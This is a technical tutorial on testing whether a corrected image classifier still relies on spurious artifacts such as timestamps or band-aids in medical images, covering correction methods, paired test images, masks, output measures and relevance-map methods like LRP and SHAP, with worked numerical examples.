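# Measuring whether a corrected model still relies on an artifact: relevance maps, TCAV scores and their statistics

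## Artifacts, correction methods and the question left after correction

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of an image into a score for each of several classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its weights until the scores match the labels as well as possible. This procedure does not take into account why an image has its label. If an incidental feature accompanies one class in the training data, using it lowers the training error just as using a genuine sign of the class would, and networks often use it. An artifact is a feature that accompanies a class in the training set but has no valid bearing on the task. A model's reliance on an artifact is the degree to which the model's output depends on that artifact.

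*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case from dermatology. In photographs of skin lesions, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, so classifiers trained on these photographs learn to associate band-aids with harmless lesions and may miss a melanoma next to one. Developers could delete the affected images and retrain, but *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out that this also discards the valid information in those images, and that training from scratch can be extremely costly. Correction instead changes the already trained model in a way meant to remove its reliance on a known artifact, and someone then has to judge whether it worked.

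### How reliance arises

Anders and colleagues show the mechanism in two dimensions. Points of two classes, A and B, are separated along the vertical axis, so a logistic regression trained on them learns a horizontal boundary. The researchers then shift some of the class A points to the right to simulate an artifact, and train again. The boundary tilts but still classifies every training point correctly, so the problem doesn't show up in training accuracy. Horizontal position, which has nothing to do with the difference between A and B, now affects the classification, and shifting a class B point to the right moves it closer to being classified as A.

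A model that relies on an artifact loses accuracy when the artifact no longer predicts the class. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square was a fixed function of the digit in the training images (255 − 25*y* for digit *y*) and random in the test images. Their network reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy without the squares, but 99.6% and 55% with them.

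Clever Hans artifacts are named after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Anders and colleagues distinguish them from backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a trigger to images of many classes and overriding their true labels. The trigger is the only evidence for the assigned label in a backdoored image, whereas an artifact nearly always appears alongside real features of the class. The artifact therefore influences the model less, and people are slower to notice it.

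### The running case: a timestamp on melanoma images

Most of the measurements are easiest to follow on one example. ISIC2019 is a dermatology dataset of 25,331 images in eight classes of lesion, some malignant and some benign. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) overlaid a printed timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images and on none of the images in the other seven classes. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and trained three common image networks: VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

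Melanoma is only one of the eight classes, so far fewer than 1% of all the images carry the timestamp. But every training image with the timestamp is a melanoma, so the timestamp predicts melanoma perfectly in the training data. The images keep their correct labels, so the timestamp imitates a natural artifact and is not a backdoor.

Adding the timestamp themselves makes measurement easier for the researchers, because they know exactly which pixels belong to it and can produce pairs of images that differ in nothing else. For artifacts already in ISIC2019, such as band-aids, rulers and skin markers, they have to estimate the affected region automatically and paste cut-out artifacts onto other images. They describe the evaluation with estimated regions as error-prone.

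Some artifacts are not confined to one region of the image. In a second controlled case, Pahde and colleagues brightened 20% of the hand radiographs in one age group of a bone-age dataset. No mask can separate the extra brightness from the bones, which rules out some corrections and measures. Artifacts can also cover part of a lesion, or share their internal representation with valid features, as skin tone may do with a lesion's colour patterns.

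### Notation

A network computes in layers. Choose one layer with *m* neurons and cut the network there. The lower part takes an image *x* and computes the activations $a(x)$, a list of *m* numbers. The upper part, the head $\tilde f$, takes those numbers and computes the class outputs, so that

$$f(x) = \tilde f(a(x)).$$

For the timestamp in VGG16, Pahde and colleagues cut after the eleventh of thirteen convolutional layers.

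The gradient $\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))$ of one class output is also a list of *m* numbers, each giving the rate at which that output changes as one activation rises and the others stay fixed. A concept activation vector (CAV), written *h*, represents the artifact as a direction in the same *m*-dimensional space. Researchers estimate it from examples with and without the artifact. The dot product $\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h$ is the rate at which the output changes when the activations move along *h*. For example, if the gradient is (2, −1), this rate is 2 when *h* is (1, 0) and 0 when *h* is (1, 2).

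### Four corrections

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), the method of Ross and colleagues, works on the pixels. It needs a mask with $m_d = 1$ for every pixel value *d* that should not matter, here those of the timestamp, and 0 elsewhere. Training continues with an extra penalty added to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{RRR}}(x) = \sum_d \Big( m_d \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat y_k \Big)^2,$$

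where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The penalty is large when small changes to the masked pixels would change the predicted probabilities. A weight λ sets its strength, and Ross and colleagues choose λ so that the penalty and the classification loss have similar magnitudes.

Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) moves the same idea inside the network. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, replace the pixel mask with the CAV and penalise

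$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big( \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h \big)^2.$$

This method needs only a label for whether each image contains the artifact, so it also works for artifacts without a location, such as brightness. The penalty can apply to all classes or to just one, so that other classes can still use the feature where it is legitimate. All layers up to and including the chosen one stay frozen during fine-tuning, because otherwise the activations would shift and *h* would no longer point in the artifact's direction.

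Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), from Anders and colleagues, requires no further training of the network. It inserts a step between the lower part and the head that overwrites the activations:

$$a'(x) = a(x) - h\,h^{\top}\big(a(x) - z\big),$$

where *h* has length 1 and *z* is the mean activation over images without the artifact. The step measures how far $a(x)$ lies from *z* along *h* and subtracts that distance. With *h* = (1, 0), *z* = (1, 2) and activations of (5, 3), the distance is 4 and the head receives (1, 3). Every image leaves the step with the same value along *h*, and all directions at right angles to *h* pass through untouched. The method therefore rests on a strong assumption, which Anders and colleagues state openly: that the network encodes everything else it needs at right angles to the artifact.

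That assumption seldom holds in practice, according to Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*. Their example is a horse classifier that uses hurdles as evidence for "horse". The direction for hurdles overlaps with the direction for stripes, so projecting out hurdles from every image makes zebras harder to recognise. Their reactive P-ClArC first runs the network as it is, then checks a condition, and applies the projection only if the condition holds:

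$$a_r(x) = \begin{cases} a'(x) & \text{if the condition holds for } x \\ a(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The condition may be that the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, or that a separate detector finds the artifact in the image. For the timestamp, this would mean correcting the model only on images it classifies as melanoma, or only on images where the detector finds a timestamp. The drawback is that the correction depends on the condition, so if the detector misses a timestamp, the model stays uncorrected on that image.

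These methods act on reliance only indirectly. RRR shrinks a gradient at certain pixels, RR-ClArC shrinks a gradient along an estimated direction, and P-ClArC flattens activations along an estimated direction. If the estimate of *h* is inaccurate, part of the artifact's signal remains in the other directions and still reaches the head. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be altered to produce almost any explanation map while its predictions stay the same. They conclude that adding a loss term, as RRR and RR-ClArC do, is not guaranteed in general to change which features the model uses. A low penalty at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that the correction worked. The corrected model needs to be tested against one trained or fine-tuned in the ordinary way, without the correction.

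### Four questions about a corrected model

"Does the model still rely on the timestamp?" can mean at least four things, and researchers measure each of them differently.

1. Does the artifact change the prediction? To find out, researchers put the timestamp on test images of every class and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on clean images.

2. Does relevance fall on the artifact? A relevance map assigns part of the model's output to each input pixel. Artifact relevance is the share of the total, in absolute values, that lands inside the timestamp's mask.

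3. Is the output sensitive to the artifact's direction? The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of examined images for which $\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h$ is positive. Researchers usually take a score near 0.5 to mean little influence, and report the distance from 0.5 as ΔTCAV.

4. Can the artifact still be read from the activations? Here they train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to tell from $a(x)$ alone whether the image has a timestamp, and record how often it succeeds.

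The first is closest to what a hospital would care about. The second and third are about how the model arrives at its output, and can show a dependence that does not appear in results on the particular test images. The fourth, unlike the others, is measured without involving the head. A probe shows what information is available at a layer, but the head may ignore that information.

In a two-dimensional example from Pahde and colleagues, the head computes the first activation minus the second, so its gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, and the artifact moves the activations along (1, 1). An image with activations (2, 0) gives an output of 2. Adding the artifact moves the activations to (3, 1), and the output is still 2. No amount of the artifact changes the output, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. The artifact is still detectable in the activations, whose sum rises from 2 to 4. If clean images cluster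 near (2, 0) and timestamped images near (3, 1), a probe that uses the sum will separate them without error. So the answer to the fourth question is yes, even though the answer to the first is no.

RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to the chosen one, so the activations there are identical before and after correction. A probe at that layer will therefore detect the timestamp equally well in the original and corrected models, even if the correction has worked perfectly.

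Large medical models also show a gap between what can be read from their activations and what is used. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses the protected characteristics it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one form of use on 230,697 chest X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. Linear probes could read a patient's sex from the models' final-layer activations with an AUROC of 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then subtracted the part of the activations that a linear regression could predict from sex, and retrained a linear classifier to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. Its AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure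 was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 patient characteristics tested.

Their test covers only linear use by a new classifier trained on frozen activations. After the subtraction, a small nonlinear network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97, so most of the information remained available to a more flexible head. The head receives only the activations, so if a timestamp changes the output, it must also change the activations, and some function of them would reveal it. That function may be nonlinear, so a linear probe that finds no timestamp does not rule out that the head responds to one.

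## Making the test images and measuring the effect on predictions

Researchers test whether a timestamp changes a model's prediction by comparing the same image with and without it. Images that already contain an artifact are less useful for this, because the artifact usually appears with the class the model associates it with and so helps the model predict correctly. Bareeva and colleagues tested a VGG16 network on ISIC2019 images that already contained band-aids, skin markers or light reflections. The network classified 78.6% of them correctly, compared with 79.5% of clean images. When the researchers overlaid reflections on test images of every class, accuracy fell to 20.1%.

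### Building the pairs

The procedure is short, but the order matters:

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test images before doing anything else.
2. Fit the CAV and the correction on the training images. Choose settings such as the layer and the penalty weight λ on the validation images.
3. Take each clean test image $x_i^-$, whatever its class, and insert the artifact to get its partner $x_i^+$.
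4. Record which pixels belong to the artifact. This record is the mask.
5. Run both the corrected and the uncorrected model on both images of every pair.

Keeping the test images out of the fitting helps prevent inflated results. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues tried values of λ across many orders of magnitude, picked the best on the validation images and reported its performance on unseen test images. Picking it on the test images would have made its performance look better than it was. Splitting by image may not be enough. The chest X-ray dataset CheXpert has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, so a random split can put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

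The simplest way to insert an artifact is to draw it. Besides timestamps, Pahde and colleagues drew a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, on 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019. They also used PTB-XL, a set of ten-second heart recordings (ECGs) with twelve channels, or leads. In half of the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart muscle), they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value. Researchers can draw an artifact on any image, but they are then testing the model on the same artifact they put into the training set. A correction that works for a drawn artifact may not work for a real one, such as a band-aid.

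For real artifacts, researchers cut the object out of one image and paste it into another. Bareeva and colleagues blend the two:

$$x^+ = r \odot z + (1 - r) \odot x^-,$$

where *z* is the image with the artifact, *r* gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where *r* is 1, the pixel comes entirely from *z*. Where *r* is 0.5, a band-aid pixel of brightness 240 over a skin pixel of 100 becomes 170. The weights come from a relevance map, which is rarely all-or-nothing, so the result can be a half-transparent band-aid unlike any in the training data.

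FunnyBirds is a synthetic dataset of 3D birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Its software can render the same scene again with one thing changed, which avoids pasting. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box this way, and the software also supplied an exact mask. In another version, where several background objects served as artifacts, they put at least ten background objects into every image so that the network could not use the amount of clutter as a cue. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues swapped the one part that defined a bird's class for another and left the rest of the bird unchanged. That part is a valid feature that the network has to use, so these pairs test whether a measure detects a dependence that certainly exists.

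Even a rendered pair can differ in more than the artifact. The green box sometimes hides the bird's beak, so the change in activations between the two images also reflects the missing beak. This change later serves as the paired reference direction. Bareeva and colleagues argue that using many pairs reduces this problem. This works only to the extent that the box covers different things in different images, and they fixed its position relative to the bird.

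### Masks and how well automatic ones fit

Drawn and rendered artifacts come with a mask. For natural ones, someone has to outline the artifact by hand in every image, or compute the outline from the network.

The computed version starts from the CAV *h*. The dot product $h^{\top}a(x)$ is a score for how strongly the artifact's direction is present in the activations. A relevance method divides this score among the input pixels, as it would a class output. Pixels that contribute much to the score probably show the artifact. Pahde and colleagues turned the resulting map into a mask with Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that makes the values on each side as similar to one another as possible. Bareeva and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.3, after discarding by hand the maps that highlighted regions unrelated to the artifact. This selection improves the masks, but it may also leave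 a test set of artifacts that are easy to locate from the network's activations.

The usual measure of how well the computed mask fits the true one is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If the true mask has 100 pixels, the computed one has 80, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Pahde and colleagues computed IoU for two drawn artifacts, using CAVs from four depths in each of two networks. HyperKvasir is a set of 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract.

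| Artifact | IoU, VGG16 | IoU, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle (ISIC2019) | 0.08–0.14 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Timestamp (HyperKvasir) | 0.26–0.60 | 0.42–0.68 |

The microscope masks fit badly because both networks responded mainly to the border of the circle, while the true mask covers the whole area. Between 45% and 68% of the relevance also fell outside the true mask, depending on the network and the layer. Early layers located the circle best, but middle layers located the timestamp best. Without any true masks, there is no way to know which layer to trust, so it seems worth outlining at least a few artifacts by hand.

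A poor mask can still be good enough for correcting a model. Pahde and colleagues ran RRR, which penalises the model's use of the masked pixels, with true masks and with Otsu masks. On images with the microscope circle, the corrected VGG16 reached an accuracy of 0.73 with either set of masks. ResNet50 reached 0.51 with true masks but 0.43 with Otsu masks. Perhaps a mask of the border is adequate when the network uses the border. But pasting with an incomplete mask produces an incomplete artifact.

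Using the same masks for correction and testing can also hide remaining reliance on the artifact. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), the same computed masks can guide the correction, build the artifact-inserted test set and define the region for measuring artifact relevance. If these masks omit part of a ruler, the correction may not address that part, and neither test will cover it. Hand-drawn masks for the test images would keep the tests from repeating the computed masks' omissions.

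### Measures at the output

Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly. In the running example, the uncorrected VGG16 in *Navigating Neural Space* had an accuracy of 0.82 on clean images and 0.28 on images with the timestamp. After RR-ClArC with a pattern CAV, its accuracy was 0.80 on clean images and 0.69 on images with the timestamp. The correction therefore reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.11.

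The gap between accuracy on clean images and on artifact-inserted images can mislead on its own. For the microscope circle, P-ClArC lowered a VGG16's accuracy on clean images from 0.85 to 0.42 and raised its accuracy on artifact-inserted images from 0.25 to 0.58. The corrected model did better with the circle than without it only because the correction had halved its accuracy on clean images. Reactive P-ClArC gave 0.84 on clean images and 0.59 on artifact-inserted images, which is clearly better even though the gap is wider.

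Accuracy counts all errors alike, whereas an artifact pushes predictions towards a particular class *c*. The false positive rate for that class captures the direction:

$$\text{FPR}_c = \frac{\text{number of images outside class } c \text{ that the model assigns to } c}{\text{number of images outside class } c}.$$

Pahde and colleagues report both measures for uncorrected models in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. The image models below are VGG16 networks, and the ECG model is a related network for time series.

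| Dataset and artifact | Favoured class | Accuracy, clean → inserted | FPR, clean → inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, microscope circle | melanoma | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.88 |
| HyperKvasir, timestamp | disease | 0.97 → 0.68 | 0.02 → 0.39 |
| CheXpert, brightness | enlarged heart | 0.83 → 0.52 | 0.07 → 0.58 |
| PTB-XL, constant signal | LVH | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.00 → 0.43 |

With the circle added, the model classified 88% of the ISIC2019 images of other lesions as melanoma. ISIC2019 has eight classes, so a circle that only degraded the images would probably have spread the errors over several classes. The false positive rate is less informative about the cause in HyperKvasir and CheXpert, which have two classes here, because every error on a healthy image is a false positive.

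In the ECG experiment, accuracy falls by only 0.02, to 0.94, even though the model wrongly reports LVH in 43% of the recordings without it. These figures are consistent with accuracy being averaged over 23 separate yes-or-no diagnoses, since an extra error rate of 0.43 on one of them would lower the average by about 0.43/23 ≈ 0.02. If each recording had a single right answer, accuracy could be 0.94 with this many errors only if almost every recording showed LVH. Accuracy also differs little between the corrections. It is 0.95 after RRR and 0.96 after both RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, while the false positive rates are 0.32, 0.09 and 0.02, respectively.

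Neither measure uses the fact that the images come in pairs. The mean paired change does:

$$\bar\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( f_c(x_i^+) - f_c(x_i^-) \big),$$

where $f_c$ is the output for class *c*. Comparing each image with itself also usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing two unrelated sets of images. In the following invented example, a model outputs a probability of melanoma and classifies an image as melanoma if the probability is above 0.5.

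| Image | True class | Clean | With timestamp | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | melanoma | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | right both times |
| 2 | melanoma | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 | wrong → right |
| 3 | benign | 0.35 | 0.65 | +0.30 | right → wrong |
| 4 | benign | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | right both times |
| 5 | benign | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 | right both times |
| 6 | benign | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 | right both times |

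Accuracy is 5/6 with and without the timestamp, because the timestamp corrects one missed melanoma but causes a false alarm on one benign lesion, image 3. The false alarm raises the false positive rate from 0 to 1/4. Without image 3, the rate would have stayed at 0, even though the timestamp raises the predicted probability of melanoma for every other benign image. The mean paired change in this probability is 1.20/6 = 0.20, and all six changes are increases.

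Researchers also have to choose whether to compare probabilities or log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Probabilities are easy to read but compress changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.999 is only 0.019 in probability, but in log-odds it is about as large as a rise from 0.18 to 0.82. If the uncorrected model is already nearly certain of melanoma, probabilities will understate what the timestamp adds. Log-odds, however, can give great weight to changes that would never affect a decision.

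### What the output measures can miss or exaggerate

An inserted object covers part of the image, which can lower accuracy even if the model has learned nothing about the object. Yang and Kim (2019) estimated this effect in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of ten kinds of scene, with every object equally common in every scene, so the objects gave no information about the scene. A scene classifier trained on these images was still slightly more accurate on images without the objects (95.5%) than on images with them (94.0%).

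They then trained further classifiers with a dog in every image of some scene classes and in none of the others. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the classifier recognised 97% of bamboo forests with a dog and 78% without. When all ten classes had dogs, the figures were 95% and 93%. In a setting like this one, a 19-point drop therefore shows that the classifier relies on the dog, but a drop of a point or two doesn't.

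A model trained without the artifact makes a useful control. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained ten VGG16 networks on ISIC2019 with a microscope circle inserted in between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. The 0% network was trained without inserted circles, so if adding one changes its output, the circle is probably hiding skin or making the image unusual. Subtracting this network's mean paired change from another network's gives a rough estimate of how much of the other network's change comes from having learned the artifact. Pahde and colleagues found natural artifacts resembling the inserted circle among the supposedly clean ISIC2019 images, so the control is imperfect in that dataset.

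Yang and Kim point out that altered images may fall outside the range of the training data, which makes it hard to say why accuracy dropped. Small details of the inserted object can also change the result. By slightly adjusting the pixels of a pasted dog, Yang and Kim made a scene classifier's output almost identical to its output without the dog, although the dog still looked like a dog. One pasted band-aid that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence about band-aids in general, and a test set should contain many different ones.

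The effect of real artifacts is hard to judge from accuracy alone. In *Navigating Neural Space*, pasting band-aids into the ISIC2019 test images lowered the accuracy of an uncorrected VGG16 from 0.83 to 0.75, and that of an uncorrected EfficientNet-B0 from 0.87 to 0.82. Pahde and colleagues attribute the small drop for EfficientNet-B0 to the artifact's small influence on that model. That may well be right, but a badly cut band-aid could also produce a small drop, and a band-aid covering the lesion could lower accuracy even if the model doesn't rely on band-aids.

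The mean change can also be small when an artifact affects predictions only in combination with something else. Suppose a timestamp raises the predicted probability of melanoma by 0.4 on dark lesions and has no effect on pale ones. If 10% of the test images show dark lesions, the mean paired change is only 0.04. Changes in opposite directions can average to zero. The spread of the individual changes, and a breakdown by class and by visible features of the lesion, can help find these effects, but only for combinations that occur in the test set.

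### Artifacts without a location

Researchers insert extra brightness by raising the pixel values of the whole image. This gives a good pair of images but no useful mask, because a mask of the entire image would contain 100% of the relevance for any model, corrected or not. Pahde and colleagues therefore do not report artifact relevance for brightness or apply RRR to it.

In the bone-age dataset, where one age group had brightened radiographs, extra brightness lowered the accuracy of an uncorrected VGG16 from 0.78 to 0.50. After RR-ClArC with a pattern CAV, accuracy was 0.78 on clean images and 0.75 on brightened ones. Brightening pixels beyond their maximum value erases detail that a radiologist would also need, so it is worth checking how many pixels reach that value. Testing several strengths of brightening helps to distinguish the effect of lost detail from the model's reliance on brightness.

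Other artifacts have no location in the image, and there is no simple way to insert them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives examples from earlier research, including the site where a chest X-ray was taken and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner. It also cites evidence that models can predict race from medical images even when human experts see no sign of it.

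Generative models can make pairs in such cases. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) present RadCF, a model that redraws a patient's X-ray with one attribute changed, such as age, sex or the direction of the X-rays. They check the pairs by regenerating an image with nothing changed and comparing it with the original, and by changing an attribute and then changing it back. They also use separate classifiers to test whether the intended attribute changed and the others stayed the same.

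These checks show that the edits can change more than the artifact. When RadCF changed the direction of the X-rays, classifiers found the intended direction in 99.6% of the images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%. They found the original effusion status (whether there was fluid around the lungs) in only 72.6%, and three competing methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2% on this measure. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors. But if an edit adds or removes an effusion, a diagnostic model may correctly change its output, and the paired change no longer measures reliance on the artifact alone.

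*RoentMod* (2025) raises a similar concern that BioMedJourneys, an earlier image editor, can introduce hallucinated changes and that radiologists had not evaluated its images. Radiologists inspecting a sample of image pairs would catch many such errors, but not changes in signals they cannot see.

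## Computing how much relevance falls on the artifact

Artifact relevance is the share of a relevance map that lands inside the artifact's mask. Paired tests need two versions of every image, but artifact relevance needs only one, so researchers can also measure it on photographs that originally contained a band-aid or a ruler. However, there are many ways to divide a model's output among pixels, and they give different shares.

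### Passing the output back through the layers

Pahde and colleagues compute their maps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts from the chosen class output and works backwards one layer at a time. Suppose neuron *j* has already received an amount of relevance $R_j$. Each neuron *i* in the layer below contributed $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to it, where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. The basic rule, LRP-0, splits $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) gives it as

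$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j .$$

The outer sum adds up the relevance that neuron *i* receives from every neuron above it. In the lowest layer, the pixels take the place of the neurons. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class output. In real networks this is only approximately true, because most layers also add a constant, the bias, which comes from no neuron below. *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables* (2020) notes that biases break the equality but does not regard this as a serious drawback.

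Take an image of two pixels, a lesion pixel with value 2 and a timestamp pixel with value 1. The network has two hidden neurons and no biases. Both neurons use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1) = 4, \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(2 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1) = 3.$$

The output for melanoma is $A + 2B = 10$. The basic rule now works backwards:

1. *A* contributed 4 to the output and *B* contributed 6, so they receive relevance of 4 and 6.
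2. Half of *A*'s input came from the lesion and half from the timestamp. Each pixel receives 2.
3. *B*'s input of 3 was 4 from the lesion minus 1 from the timestamp. The lesion receives 4/3 of 6, which is 8, and the timestamp receives −1/3 of 6, which is −2.
4. In total, the lesion has 10 and the timestamp has 0.

Zero is a sensible answer here because setting the timestamp pixel to 0 lowers *A* to 2 and raises *B* to 4, so the output is still 10.

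The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 5 and −4.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the two fractions are 50 and −49, so a slight change in the image can change them greatly. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small number ε, which shrinks the fractions but also loses some of the relevance. With ε = 1, which is large for this example, the lesion receives 6.91, the timestamp receives 0.09, and the remaining 3 units are lost. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) proposes a different definition of contribution that avoids dividing by values near zero and needs no such constant.

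The z-plus rule drops negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{i'} \max(z_{i'j}, 0)} R_j .$$

In the example, the timestamp's negative contribution to *B* no longer counts. The lesion gets all 6 units from *B*, while the timestamp keeps its 2 units from *A*. The timestamp therefore has 20% of the relevance, although removing it would not change the output. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes z-plus as possibly the most stable or least noisy option. That is an advantage for looking at maps, but z-plus does not show when two effects of an artifact cancel out, which is a drawback for measuring reliance.

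Z-plus is a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one image network, while α = 1 and β = 0, which is z-plus, was more stable on a deeper one. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a common composite of rules that applies the basic rule to fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule to convolutional layers. A variant adds a flat rule at the bottom of the network, which spreads relevance equally over all connected pixels. This gives a smoother map but also pushes some relevance across the edge of the mask, which could matter for the thin digits of a timestamp. A paper that reports artifact relevance "measured with LRP" has not fully specified its measure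 unless it gives the rule for each layer.

### Other ways to make the map

The simplest alternative, Gradient×Input, multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. In networks whose only activation function is ReLU, this gives the same map as LRP-0, the basic rule of LRP, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. Tests of Gradient×Input in such networks therefore also apply to LRP-0, but not to z-plus or the composites.

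Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

Integrated Gradients can miss dark artifacts because it multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. If the baseline is black, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so the black surround of a microscope image receives no relevance however strongly the network uses it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that Integrated Gradients tends to produce very fine-grained maps, whereas LRP tends to group relevance on features of the image.

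Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class output with respect to the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In ResNet50, that layer is coarse, with only 7 × 7 positions for a standard 224 × 224 image, so each position corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The relevance of a small timestamp therefore spreads onto the skin around it, and a tight mask will miss much of that relevance.

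SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) measures relevance by leaving parts of the image out. A part's relevance is the average change in the model's output when that part is added, over all orders in which the parts could be added. Doing this pixel by pixel would take far too long, so researchers first divide the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Pahde and colleagues used this approach to locate artifacts in vision transformers because they saw no reliable method for passing relevance backwards through them. They warn that the predefined patches greatly limit where relevance can be assigned. If one superpixel contains half a ruler and some skin, SHAP cannot separate the two, whatever its settings.

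All but Grad-CAM can be applied to the two-pixel example. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the baseline and the missing pixels are 0.

| Method | Lesion | Timestamp | Timestamp's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| LRP, epsilon rule with ε = 1 | 6.91 | 0.09 | 1% |
| SHAP | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 8 | 2 | 20% |

The timestamp raises the output from 0 to 2 on an otherwise blank image and adds nothing when the lesion is already there, so SHAP gives it the average, 1 unit. Whether that counts as reliance depends on whether one cares about images in which the lesion is faint. Comparing a share of 10% for one model with 20% for another is of little use unless both come from the same method with the same settings.

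### From a map to a share

Artifact relevance is the sum of absolute relevance inside the mask *M* divided by the sum over the whole image:

$$\text{artifact relevance} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} |R_p|}{\sum_{p} |R_p|}.$$

A relevance map for a colour image has three values per pixel, and researchers usually add these up before taking the absolute value. The order matters because values of 3, −2 and −1 sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 6.

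Not everyone uses absolute values. Yang and Kim keep only positive relevance, and others add up the signed values as they are. Here is an invented 4 × 4 map in which the artifact covers the last two pixels of the bottom row, in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 6 & 5 & -1 \\ 2 & 4 & 3 & -2 \\ -3 & 0 & \mathbf{6} & \mathbf{-4} \end{pmatrix}$$

| Version | Inside the mask | Whole map | Share |
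|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Positive only | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Signed | 2 | 20 | 10% |

The signed share is a reasonable measure of how much of the output the artifact accounts for on balance, but it is awkward as a percentage because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. If the −4 were −8, the signed share would be −2/16, or −12.5%. When positive and negative relevance nearly cancel over the whole image, it can be far above 100%.

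The positive-only share misses artifacts that count against a class. A network that relies on band-aids lowers its melanoma score when the image contains one, so the band-aid would have negative relevance in a melanoma map and a positive-only share of zero. The absolute share includes these artifacts, which is a good reason to prefer it for measuring reliance. But an artifact whose pixels push the output up and down by equal amounts also gets a high absolute share. Reporting the signed sum as well would show when this happens.

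### Which output, which images, compared with what

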